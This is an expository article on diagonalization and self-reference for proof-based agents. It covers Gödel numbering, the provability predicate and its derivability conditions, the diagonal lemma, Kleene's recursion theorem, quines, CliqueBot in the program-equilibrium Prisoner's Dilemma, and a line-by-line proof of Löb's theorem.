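# Diagonalization and self-reference for agents that reason about their own code

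## What a program needs in order to prove things about programs

Diagonalization is a technique from mathematical logic for constructing a sentence or a program that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel used it in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised decision-makers mathematically, use it to define programs that decide what to do by searching for proofs. Some of those proofs must be about the searching program itself.

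In this task, a program may take an action only if it finds a proof of a given sentence about what a program will do. The sentence may concern the searching program itself, an identical copy running on another machine, or a rewritten version that is due to replace it. Much of the research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit group. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the subject, identifies the common theme as the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

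*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the dilemma when the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program could try to predict its opponent by simulating it, but two programs that both do this simulate each other forever. It might instead be able to prove what its opponent will output without running it. To look for such a proof, a program needs an exact notion of proof and a language that can refer to programs and proofs, and arithmetic is enough for both.

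### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from old ones. For example, the rule modus ponens lets us derive B from A and A → B. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the theorem, and T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves φ. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine because each line only has to be checked against the axioms and finitely many earlier lines.

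The default theory in this field is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order system of arithmetic. ("First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, and not over sets of numbers.) Its language has a symbol for zero, a prime mark for "the next number after", and symbols for addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical operations. The numeral for two is 0″. Six axioms fix the basic behaviour of these symbols:

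- zero is not the successor of any number
- numbers with the same successor are equal
- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′
- x × 0 = 0
- x × y′ = (x × y) + x

PA adds induction to these. For every formula φ(x), it has an axiom stating that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can recognise them, so proof checking stays mechanical.

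For example, here is a proof that one plus one is two. The fourth axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the third gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

### Turning formulas into numbers

PA's variables range over numbers, so a sentence of PA can concern a formula or a program only through some number that stands for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a standard coding. Each symbol gets a fixed number: 1 for the zero symbol, 2 for the prime mark, 5 for the equals sign, and so on. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers then serve as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5:

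2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

So 2430 is the Gödel number of 0 = 0, which logicians write as ⌜0 = 0⌝. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so we can also recover an expression from its Gödel number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The false equation 0 = 0′ has the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2 and the Gödel number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070.

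A proof is a sequence of formulas and source code is a string of symbols, so the same method gives each proof and each program a number. Any coding works as long as a machine can do both the encoding and the decoding.

### Checking, searching and truth

Take the false equation numbered 119,070. Three different questions arise about it, and it is easy to run them together.

A program can always determine whether a given number p encodes a PA proof of that equation. It decodes p, checks the lines and halts.

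Deciding whether any such p exists is much harder. A program can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it will eventually reach a proof if one exists. If there is no proof, the search runs forever, and failing so far never rules out finding a proof later. A cleverer search doesn't help in general, because a machine can list PA's theorems but no algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is one of them.

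Whether the equation is true depends only on the natural numbers, not on what can be proved. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in PA. No algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking the theorem to show that some truths could never be proved by anyone. Unprovability is always relative to a theory, and a theory that takes the unproved sentence as an axiom proves it in one line.

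An agent discussed here has a rule that refers to the existence of a proof. The machine running the agent can only check proofs one at a time, and the agent's programmer presumably cares whether the sentence to be proved is true.

### How arithmetic describes computation

Once programs have numbers, PA must also be able to prove what they do. The representability theorem shows that it can. A formula A(x, y) represents a function f if, whenever f(a) = b, PA proves that b is the only number y for which A(a, y) holds. Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, states the theorem for every computable function, and for a theory weaker than PA that lacks induction. The proof first gives formulas for a few simple functions, such as addition, multiplication and comparison of two numbers. It then shows how to get formulas for functions built from others by feeding one function's output into another or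 by searching for the least input at which a function gives zero. These two operations generate all the computable functions from the simple ones.

The same holds for any relation that an algorithm can decide. There is a formula R(x, y) such that PA proves R(a, b) if the pair (a, b) is in the relation and ¬R(a, b) if it isn't.

If a program halts on some input and returns an answer, PA can prove that it returns that answer. The proof can retrace the computation, but sometimes a shorter one exists. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then returns C, a short proof by induction can establish the output without going through all trillion steps. Programs that never halt are harder to prove things about. "This program halts" means that a completed run exists, and PA can refute some false claims of this kind but not others.

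### The provability predicate

Proof checking is an algorithm, so PA has a formula for it. Write Prf(x, y) for the formula that represents the relation "x encodes a PA proof of the formula numbered y". The provability predicate puts "there is an x" in front:

□φ is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝).

So □(0 = 0) is the sentence ∃x Prf(x, 2430), a claim that some number bears a complicated arithmetical relation to 2430. The box abbreviates a very long formula made of symbols PA already has.

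Nearly everything that agents do with □ rests on three facts, the derivability conditions.

If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Some number p encodes a PA proof of φ. The proof checker accepts p, so by representability PA proves Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝). PA therefore also proves ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), which is □φ.

PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. Combining proofs this way is a simple operation on their code numbers, and PA can prove that it always works.

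PA proves □φ → □□φ for the following reason. PA proves every true sentence of the form "there is a number with a given checkable property", because it can verify an example. PA can also prove this fact about itself, and □φ has that form. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) describes this as the usual route.

The last condition does not follow from the first, despite their resemblance, according to *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021). The rule "if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ" starts from an actual proof with a definite number. Establishing □φ → □□φ requires reasoning inside PA about an unspecified proof number x, which takes a separate and laborious induction. The rule also does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. The conditions do not include the converse, □φ → φ, either, and by Löb's theorem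 PA proves it only for sentences φ that PA already proves.

A predicate can pick out exactly the right theorems and still fail the derivability conditions. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised one that holds of φ when some number encodes a proof of φ and no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, the second clause never excludes anything, so the predicate agrees with □ on every sentence. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 0′ is not provable in Rosser's sense. Some number n encodes a PA proof of ¬(0 = 0′). PA can check that no number up to n encodes a proof of 0 = 0′, and any larger number fails the second clause because of n. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) explains that at least one of the last two derivability conditions must therefore fail for Rosser's predicate. Two proof searches may thus accept the same sentences and still differ in what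 PA can prove about the searches, so it matters how an agent's code describes its search.

### Consistency, soundness and the theories PA+n

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove the absurd sentence 0 = 0′, written ⊥. The arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥ therefore expresses the consistency of PA.

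A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove ¬□⊥, so PA remains consistent when □⊥ is added as an axiom. The resulting theory is unsound because □⊥ is false.

An agent that acts on proofs can act on a falsehood if its theory proves one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) analyses a program that cooperates if a theory proves that its opponent will. It assumes that the theory is sound, so that whatever the theory proves about the programs' outputs is true. For opponents that always halt, consistency would be enough, because if such an opponent defects, PA proves that it defects, and a consistent extension of PA can't also prove that it cooperates. The stronger assumption of soundness matters when the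 opponent's behaviour depends on an unlimited search, such as a search through all possible proofs.

Some agents need to reason about what PA fails to prove, so they use a sequence of stronger theories. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n an axiom stating that PA+n is consistent. The axiom added in PA+1 is ¬□⊥. The axiom added in PA+2 is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, because PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes ¬□⊥, that is, when PA proves □⊥.

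The first rung already makes a difference. Take a false equation such as 2 + 2 = 5. PA refutes it, so PA proves 2 + 2 = 5 → ⊥. The first two derivability conditions turn this into

PA ⊢ □(2 + 2 = 5) → □⊥.

PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it immediately proves ¬□(2 + 2 = 5), meaning that PA has no proof of the equation. If PA is consistent, it can't prove ¬□(2 + 2 = 5) itself. Anything follows from ⊥, so PA proves □⊥ → □(2 + 2 = 5). If PA also proved ¬□(2 + 2 = 5), it would prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

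For each particular number p, PA can prove that p does not encode a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, because that only requires checking p. But it cannot prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof.

The same gap appears with programs. Barasz and colleagues consider DefectBot, a program that returns "defect" on every input. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but PA does not prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. PA+1 does. Now suppose another program cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot will cooperate. This second program will defect, but proving that it will requires proving that PA has no such proof, so PA+1 can predict the defection and PA cannot.

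Each step from PA+n to PA+(n+1) adds an assumption. If PA is sound, then every PA+n is sound, since each new axiom is true, but the axioms are not evidence for their own truth. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory trivially proves its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reason to trust it.

### What counts as an agent

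A proof-based agent is a program, or a formula with one free variable, whose action depends on whether a proof of a particular sentence exists. Barasz and colleagues consider both versions. In the first, an agent is a program that takes another agent's source code as input and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). In the second, an agent is a formula X with one free variable. Substituting the Gödel number of a formula Y for that variable gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false.

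The program and formula versions have different weaknesses. A program with the rule "return C if PA proves S, otherwise return D" can never return D, because an unsuccessful search for a proof never ends. A real program has to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and proving theorems about such programs requires tracking the length of each proof. The formula version avoids this problem because □S is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. But some formulas give sentences that no PA+n can prove or disprove. Barasz and colleagues use formulas in their proofs, on the grounds that versions of the same theorems hold for programs with suitable length limits.

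The sentence S usually mentions the agent whose rule contains it, but a formula cannot refer to itself by containing the written-out numeral for its own Gödel number n. That numeral is a zero followed by n prime marks, so the formula would have more than n symbols. Under the prime coding, a formula with more than n symbols has a Gödel number greater than n, which contradicts the assumption that its number is n. The diagonal lemma provides this self-reference indirectly.

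## Giving a program or a sentence access to its own text

A program might follow the rule "this program acts if there is a proof that this program acts". To search for such a proof, the program needs the exact sentence to prove, and that sentence has to refer to one particular program. So we have to replace "this program" with something that a computer, or a formula of PA, can use.

### Why the obvious replacements fail

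The most direct idea is to paste in the program's text. Start with a text that has a blank in it:

T₀: Act if there is a proof that the program "____" acts.

Copying T₀ into its own blank gives a longer text, T₁, which quotes T₀. The program is now T₁, but its proof search would be about T₀ instead of T₁. Copying T₁ into the blank gives T₂, which quotes T₁ instead of itself. Repeating this never produces a text that quotes itself, because a text that contained a full quotation of itself and even one more character would be longer than itself.

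Naming the program Alice would let us write the shorter instruction "Act if there is a proof that Alice acts". But "Alice" is not a symbol in PA's language, and PA has no axiom connecting that name to any number. IssaRice, in *Diagonalization lemma*, makes the same point about the phrase "this sentence itself", which is available in English but not in arithmetic.

Programming languages do let a function call itself by name, so we could try running the program to see what it does:

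```python
def act():
    if act() == "yes":
        return "yes"
    return "no"
```

To compute `act()`, the computer must first compute `act()`, so it never reaches an answer. The same regress occurs when two programs simulate each other.

A program can avoid the regress by searching for a proof about its output, since the search requires only the program's own text and can be done without first computing the output.

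### A program that rebuilds its own text

A program can't contain a full quotation of itself, but it can contain instructions for building one. This Python program prints exactly its own two lines:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The variable `s` holds a template for the whole program. In it, `%r` marks a blank, `\n` a line break and `%%` a percent sign. The expression `s % s` fills the blank in `s` with `s` itself, in quotation marks. That produces the program's first line, and the rest of the template produces the second. This program is a quine, meaning that it prints its own text without reading it from outside.

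The template is shorter than the program because it has a blank where the program has a quotation. The program assembles its full text only when it runs, so no text has to contain a complete quotation of itself.

It can then do something other than print the text:

```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

After the second line runs, the variable `me` holds the text of the entire program. The third line counts the characters in `me` and prints 67, the correct length of these three lines with no line break at the end.

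We can replace `print(len(me))` with any other routine, as long as we make the same change in the template. For example, the routine could construct the sentence "the program with text `me` outputs yes", search for a proof of it, and output yes if it finds one. That is the rule we started with, and no step in it is circular. If the search routine is in the same file, the template must also contain its text, which roughly doubles the file's length.

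### The diagonal lemma

The same construction works for sentences of arithmetic. If θ(x) is a formula with one free variable, we can replace x with the numeral for the formula's own Gödel number to get the sentence θ(⌜θ⌝). For example, if the formula "x is even" had the Gödel number 500, the sentence would be "500 is even".

Let diag be the function that takes the code of θ(x) to the code of θ(⌜θ⌝). It substitutes a formula's code into the formula itself, just as `s % s` substitutes the template into itself. The name comes from a table with a row for each formula and a column for each formula's code. Each cell contains the sentence we get by substituting the column's code into the row's formula, and the sentences θ(⌜θ⌝) lie along the diagonal.

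As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, we can apply a formula to its own code in this way. The function diag avoids the problem with pasting because it needs only the code of the formula before the substitution.

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

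The proof constructs ψ:

1. Let β(x) := F(diag(x)). In words, β holds of the code of a formula if F holds of the code of that formula applied to itself.
2. Let ψ := β(⌜β⌝).
3. By the definition of β, ψ is F(diag(⌜β⌝)).
4. By the definition of diag, diag(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is the code of ψ.
5. PA can carry out the computation in step 4, so it proves diag(⌜β⌝) = ⌜ψ⌝.
6. Substituting equals for equals in step 3, PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

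PA has no symbol for diag, so strictly speaking β(x) is an abbreviation. Since diag is computable, the representability theorem provides a formula Diag(x, y) that represents it, and β(x) is short for

∃y (Diag(x, y) ∧ F(y)).

PA proves that ⌜ψ⌝ is the only y for which Diag(⌜β⌝, y) holds. So "some y with Diag(⌜β⌝, y) satisfies F" is provably equivalent to "⌜ψ⌝ satisfies F".

The construction is not circular because we write β first, then compute its code, and then substitute the code into β. In the words of *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), "No sentence is assumed to be available before it is constructed." Gödel's 1931 paper gives the same defence in a footnote, which Kripke quotes in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference* (2020). Gödel's sentence at first only asserts that a certain formula, described as the result of a substitution, is unprovable. It then turns out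 that this formula is the sentence itself.

We can now write the rule about acting as a sentence. Let F(x) be the provability predicate, ∃p Prf(p, x). The lemma gives a sentence ψ with

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ □ψ.

If ψ represents "the agent acts", then the agent acts exactly when PA proves that it acts. The property F doesn't have to be decidable, and "is provable in PA" is undecidable. The lemma guarantees that ψ exists but doesn't settle whether the equivalence determines ψ's truth value.

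### An example with quotation marks

The construction is easier to follow in a small language that uses quotation marks in place of Gödel numbers. The language has two operations:

- LONG(a) is true if the expression a has more than 20 characters.
- diag(a) takes an expression a that contains the letter x, and replaces that x with a in quotation marks.

We want a sentence that is true exactly when it has more than 20 characters itself. Following the proof, F(x) is LONG(x), so β is

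LONG(diag(x)).

This has 13 characters. To get ψ, we put the quotation of β in place of the x:

LONG(diag("LONG(diag(x))")).

To find out whether ψ is true, we work out which expression `diag("LONG(diag(x))")` stands for. The function diag takes the expression LONG(diag(x)) and replaces its x with that same expression in quotation marks. The result is LONG(diag("LONG(diag(x))")), which is ψ, character for character. So ψ is true if it has more than 20 characters. It has 27, so it is true.

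The same steps work for properties other than length. Replacing LONG with a predicate for "has no proof" gives Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. In *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, Serény compares the construction to a puzzle about adjectives. An adjective is heterological if it doesn't describe itself, like "long", which is not a long word. The paradox is that "heterological" is heterological exactly when it isn't. If F meant "is not true", β would play the role of "heterological" and ψ would be β applied to itself. PA would then prove that ψ is true exactly when it isn't, so no formula of PA can define truth for all of PA's sentences, which is Tarski's theorem.

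### The recursion theorem

The diagonal lemma produces a sentence, but an agent that runs on a computer is a program. The corresponding result for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem. It states that for any program t that takes two inputs, there is a program e that, on every input x, does exactly what t does on the inputs e and x, including running forever if t does. We can therefore write t as if it will receive the final program's source code as an input, and the theorem supplies a program that behaves the same way without being given its own source code.

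The proof is short. For any two-input program q, let s(q) be the text of this one-input program:

On input x, run q on the inputs q and x.

A computer can write out s(q) when given q, because it only has to insert the text of q as data. Now let r be the following two-input program:

On inputs q and x, compute s(q), then run t on the inputs s(q) and x.

Finally, let e be s(r). On input x, e runs r on the inputs r and x. Then r computes s(r), which is e, and runs t on the inputs e and x, as the theorem requires.

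The function s plays the same role here as diag in the lemma. If t returns its first input, e is a quine. If t returns the length of its first input, e does the same thing as the program that printed 67.

The recursion theorem is the right tool when the agent has to run, which requires a rule that a computer can carry out, such as comparing two texts or checking all proofs up to some length. The diagonal lemma is better suited to agents that are formulas, because their rules can refer to the existence of a proof of any length. It also gives the equivalence as a theorem of PA, which other proofs can then use. The recursion theorem is a fact about what e does, so reasoning about e in PA also requires checking that PA can prove that fact. This is routine, because PA can verify the construction of e from r. Barasz and colleagues use the informal word "quining" for both methods.

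Both results date from the 1930s. *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) credits the diagonal lemma to Carnap in 1934, three years after Gödel used the construction for his incompleteness theorem. Smith (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, disputes this credit, arguing that Carnap showed only that the equivalence ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝) is true, not that the theory proves it. A true equivalence that PA couldn't prove would be of little use to agents that act on proofs.

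Kleene published the recursion theorem in 1938. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, the theorem and its complete proof appear without announcement in the last two lines of a section of a short note. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* (2006) reconstructs how Gödel probably arrived at his sentence from Cantor's diagonal argument about infinite sets, and derives Kleene's theorem in a similar way.

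### Sentences with a search limit

An agent that must eventually answer has to limit its search. We write □ₖφ for the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k characters". In the bounded version of our rule, the agent with limit k acts if there is a proof of at most k characters that this agent acts.

The ordinary diagonal lemma handles each limit separately. It gives one sentence for k = 1,000, another for k = 1,001 and so on, each with its own proof of equivalence. But an argument about what happens for every sufficiently large k needs a single theorem that covers all of them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a parametric diagonal lemma for this purpose. For every formula G(n, k), there is a formula ψ(k) such that

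⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k)).

Critch states it for any number of parameters, and for any first-order theory that can represent all computable functions.

The proof changes only one thing. If θ(n, k) is a formula with two free variables, let e(⌜θ⌝) be the code of θ(⌜θ⌝, k), in which the first variable now has a value and k is still free. (On numbers that don't encode such a formula, e returns 0.) Define

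β(n, k) := G(e(n), k) and ψ(k) := β(⌜β⌝, k).

Then ψ(k) is G(e(⌜β⌝), k), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of the formula β(⌜β⌝, k), which is ψ. Since e leaves k free, the equivalence holds for all k at once.

There is a catch in applying this. ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of the formula with k still free, but an agent with limit 1,000 needs a proof of the particular sentence ψ(1000). Critch therefore uses a second computable function, Eval₁, which takes ⌜ψ⌝ and a number k to the code of ψ(k). If we choose G(n, k) to mean "the formula with code Eval₁(n, k) has a proof of at most k characters", the lemma gives

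⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ □ₖψ(k)).

This is the bounded rule.

The way the theory writes numbers also matters. In ordinary PA, the numeral for k takes k + 1 characters, so if the sentence ψ(k) contains that numeral, it is too long to be the last line of a proof with at most k characters. Critch avoids this by using a proof system that writes numbers in binary, where 5 is 101 and the length of a numeral grows only with the logarithm of the number.

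### Literal and equivalent self-reference

The diagonal lemma makes ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) "provably equivalent sentences", as *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) puts it, but they are not the same sentence. In PA's symbols, ψ begins with "there is a y" and contains the formula Diag, while F(⌜ψ⌝) is the formula F with an enormous numeral in it, so they have different Gödel numbers.

A sentence ψ is a fixed point of F if PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), but a fixed point need not refer to itself. For example, let F(x) be "x is even". In the prime coding from the previous section, 0 = 0 has the Gödel number 2430. PA proves both 0 = 0 and that 2430 is even, so it proves that they are equivalent. This makes 0 = 0 a fixed point of F, though nobody would read it as a statement about its own Gödel number.

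*Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) sets out a stricter test, the Kreisel–Henkin criterion. To pass, a sentence must have the form F(t), where t is an expression for a number that the theory proves is the code of F(t), so the sentence literally applies F to its own code.

If the language has a function symbol for diag, the sentence from the proof of the diagonal lemma passes, with diag(⌜β⌝) as t. With PA's basic symbols, a standard coding and standard numerals, there is generally no such sentence, according to Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-reference Upfront*. There are several ways to get one:

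- We can add function symbols for computable operations such as diag.
- We can change the coding. Kripke starts with a prime coding that uses only odd primes, so that every code is odd and the even numbers are free. For each formula A(x), he then picks an even number m and makes it the code of the formula ∃x (x = m ∧ A(x)), which contains the numeral for m.
- We can add names. For each formula A(x), Kripke adds a new constant a and an axiom a = n, where n is the Gödel number of A(a). The number n is easy to compute because A(a) contains the single symbol a and not the numeral for n.

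The last method justifies using the bare name from earlier in the section. Kripke illustrates it informally by giving the name "Jack" to the string of words "Jack is short". This isn't viciously circular, because we can name a string of words before anyone has interpreted it. Once the string has its name, it is a meaningful sentence about itself. The new axioms don't let the theory prove anything new about numbers, because we can turn any proof that uses them into an ordinary proof by replacing each constant with its numeral.

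Critics regard the special codings as contrived because they can give a formula a smaller code than a numeral inside it. Grabmayr and Visser avoid this by using binary-style numerals. They construct a computable coding in which every expression has a larger code than any of its parts, and yet for every formula A(x) there is a number n that is the code of A(n). So the argument that a formula can't contain the numeral for its own Gödel number depends on writing numerals with prime marks.

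None of this affects what agents do if they use the standard provability predicate. Halbach (2021) explains why in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*. If a provability predicate satisfies the derivability conditions, all its fixed points are provably equivalent. Suppose PA proves ψ ↔ □ψ. Then it proves □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ. This argument doesn't depend on how we found ψ. The fixed points of "is not provable" are also all equivalent, since each is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

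For other predicates, the choice of self-referential sentence or coding matters. PA can't define truth for all of its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. For every sentence φ within that level, PA proves that φ is equivalent to "φ is true". So 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are both fixed points, and whether "the" sentence equivalent to its own truth is provable depends on how we construct it. A sentence that literally states that its own code is even is true under the prime coding, which gives every expression an even code, but false under a coding that uses only odd primes.

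Even the Kreisel–Henkin criterion doesn't always settle the matter. Write Prov(x) for ∃p Prf(p, x), and suppose our language has a symbol for diag. The lemma's construction then gives a term t that denotes the code of the sentence

t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).

Let t be a term that denotes the code of the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t). PA refutes this sentence because it proves t = t. Now let Prov′(x) be the predicate x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x). If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the one sentence that Prov′ excludes, so Prov′ still picks out exactly PA's theorems. The sentence with code t is Prov′(t), so it literally states its own provability in the sense of Prov′, yet PA refutes it. Applying the usual diagonal construction to Prov′ gives a different sentence that also states its own provability in this sense, and PA proves that one. Georg Kreisel published the first example of this kind in 1953, and this simpler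 version is due to Leon Henkin.

Grabmayr and colleagues call fixed points like Prov′(t) accidental because they come from a trick with one predicate rather than a general method. But Halbach reports Albert Visser's result that even the usual general construction gives a refutable sentence for some predicates that pick out exactly the theorems. Anyone who designs an agent around a proof search should therefore check that its provability predicate satisfies the derivability conditions, because then any fixed point will work.

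The difference between literal self-reference and provable equivalence also matters if the theory might be unsound. An unsound theory can prove a false equivalence, so ψ could be true while F(⌜ψ⌝) is false. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) points out that with direct self-reference, moving between ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) requires no extra assumptions about soundness.

### CliqueBot, an agent that recognises exact copies

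The simplest agent that uses its own text compares it with the text of its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, it cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Howard and McAfee each described such a program, and Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. As a quine, it takes three lines:

```python
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nmove = lambda other: "C" if other == me else "D"'
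me = s % s
move = lambda other: "C" if other == me else "D"
```

The function `move` takes the opponent's source code as `other` and returns C or D. When two copies of CliqueBot play each other, `other` equals `me` in each, so both cooperate. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot by defecting while it cooperates, because CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate back.

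Critch uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. If your opponent has submitted CliqueBot, submitting CliqueBot gets you 2. If you submit any other program, your opponent defects and you get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is stable even in a single round. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

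But the agreement is fragile. Suppose one player adds a comment, `# version 2`, to the end of the last line. Python ignores comments, so the program does exactly what it did before. But the original CliqueBot now defects, because the other program's text differs from its own.

The edited program does even worse. Its template doesn't include the comment, so its variable `me` still holds the original text. It therefore cooperates with the original program, which defects against it, and the edited program gets 0. It also defects against exact copies of itself. If the player adds the comment to the template, the edited program cooperates with its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other.

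The same thing happens with formulas. The parametric diagonal lemma, with x = n as the formula G(n, x), gives a CliqueBot for which PA proves

ψ(x) ↔ x = ⌜ψ⌝.

The formula "ψ(x) and 0 = 0" is provably equivalent to ψ(x) for every x, but it has a different Gödel number. It cooperates with ψ, but ψ defects against it and it defects against itself, because both formulas cooperate only with the exact text of ψ, not with every provably equivalent formula.

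Barasz and colleagues note that two CliqueBots with different Gödel numberings would also defect against each other, and Critch makes the same point about versions written in C++ and Python. We could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. An agent that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate can work this out itself.

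## Checking that a self-referential definition has a definite answer

We used the diagonal lemma to define an agent that acts exactly when PA proves that it acts. If p stands for "the agent acts", its rule is the equation p ↔ □p. We still have to find out whether p is true, and whether any two sentences that satisfy the equation must be equivalent.

### Circular equations without a box

Some circular equations don't determine an answer. No truth value satisfies p ↔ ¬p, so an agent can't follow the rule "act exactly when you don't act". Both truth values satisfy p ↔ p, so the rule "act exactly when you act" allows the agent either to act or not to act.

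If PA is consistent, the diagonal lemma can't produce a sentence p for which PA proves p ↔ ¬p. The lemma yields equivalences of the form p ↔ F(⌜p⌝), where F is a formula about code numbers. For F(⌜p⌝) to amount to ¬p, F(x) would have to mean "the sentence with code x is not true". Tarski's theorem, which we met with the puzzle about "heterological", shows that no such formula exists. Suppose there were a formula True(x) such that PA proved φ ↔ True(⌜φ⌝) for every sentence φ. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence λ with PA ⊢ λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), so PA would prove True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), which is a contradiction.

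A stronger theory, such as set theory, can define truth for PA's sentences but not for its own. Assigning probabilities to sentences instead of truth values partly gets around the theorem.

The provability predicate has only some of the properties that True(x) was supposed to have. If PA proves φ, it proves □φ, but it doesn't prove □φ → φ in general. Applying the lemma to "is not provable" gives λ ↔ ¬□λ, which isn't a contradiction because λ and □λ can have different truth values.

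### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin published a short problem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He considered a formula with Gödel number q that expresses that the formula with Gödel number q is provable, and asked whether it is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable). Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that the question looks naive. There are many theories, codings and ways to write a provability predicate, and in 1952 nobody had reason to expect that they would all give the same answer.

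Truth values alone don't determine H either, because H ↔ □H holds both when H is true and provable and when H is false and unprovable.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that the sentence is provable. His first version covered only Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested a more general statement. Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, and Henkin confirmed it. The general statement is now called Löb's theorem:

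If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses the three derivability conditions, which we can label as follows:

- D1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ
- D2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- D3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ

Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Each line of this table is then a theorem of PA:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1 on line 2 |
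| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2 on line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → φ | line 8 and the assumption |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | D1 on line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

The first eight lines hold for every φ. The assumption comes in only at line 9, which replaces □φ with φ.

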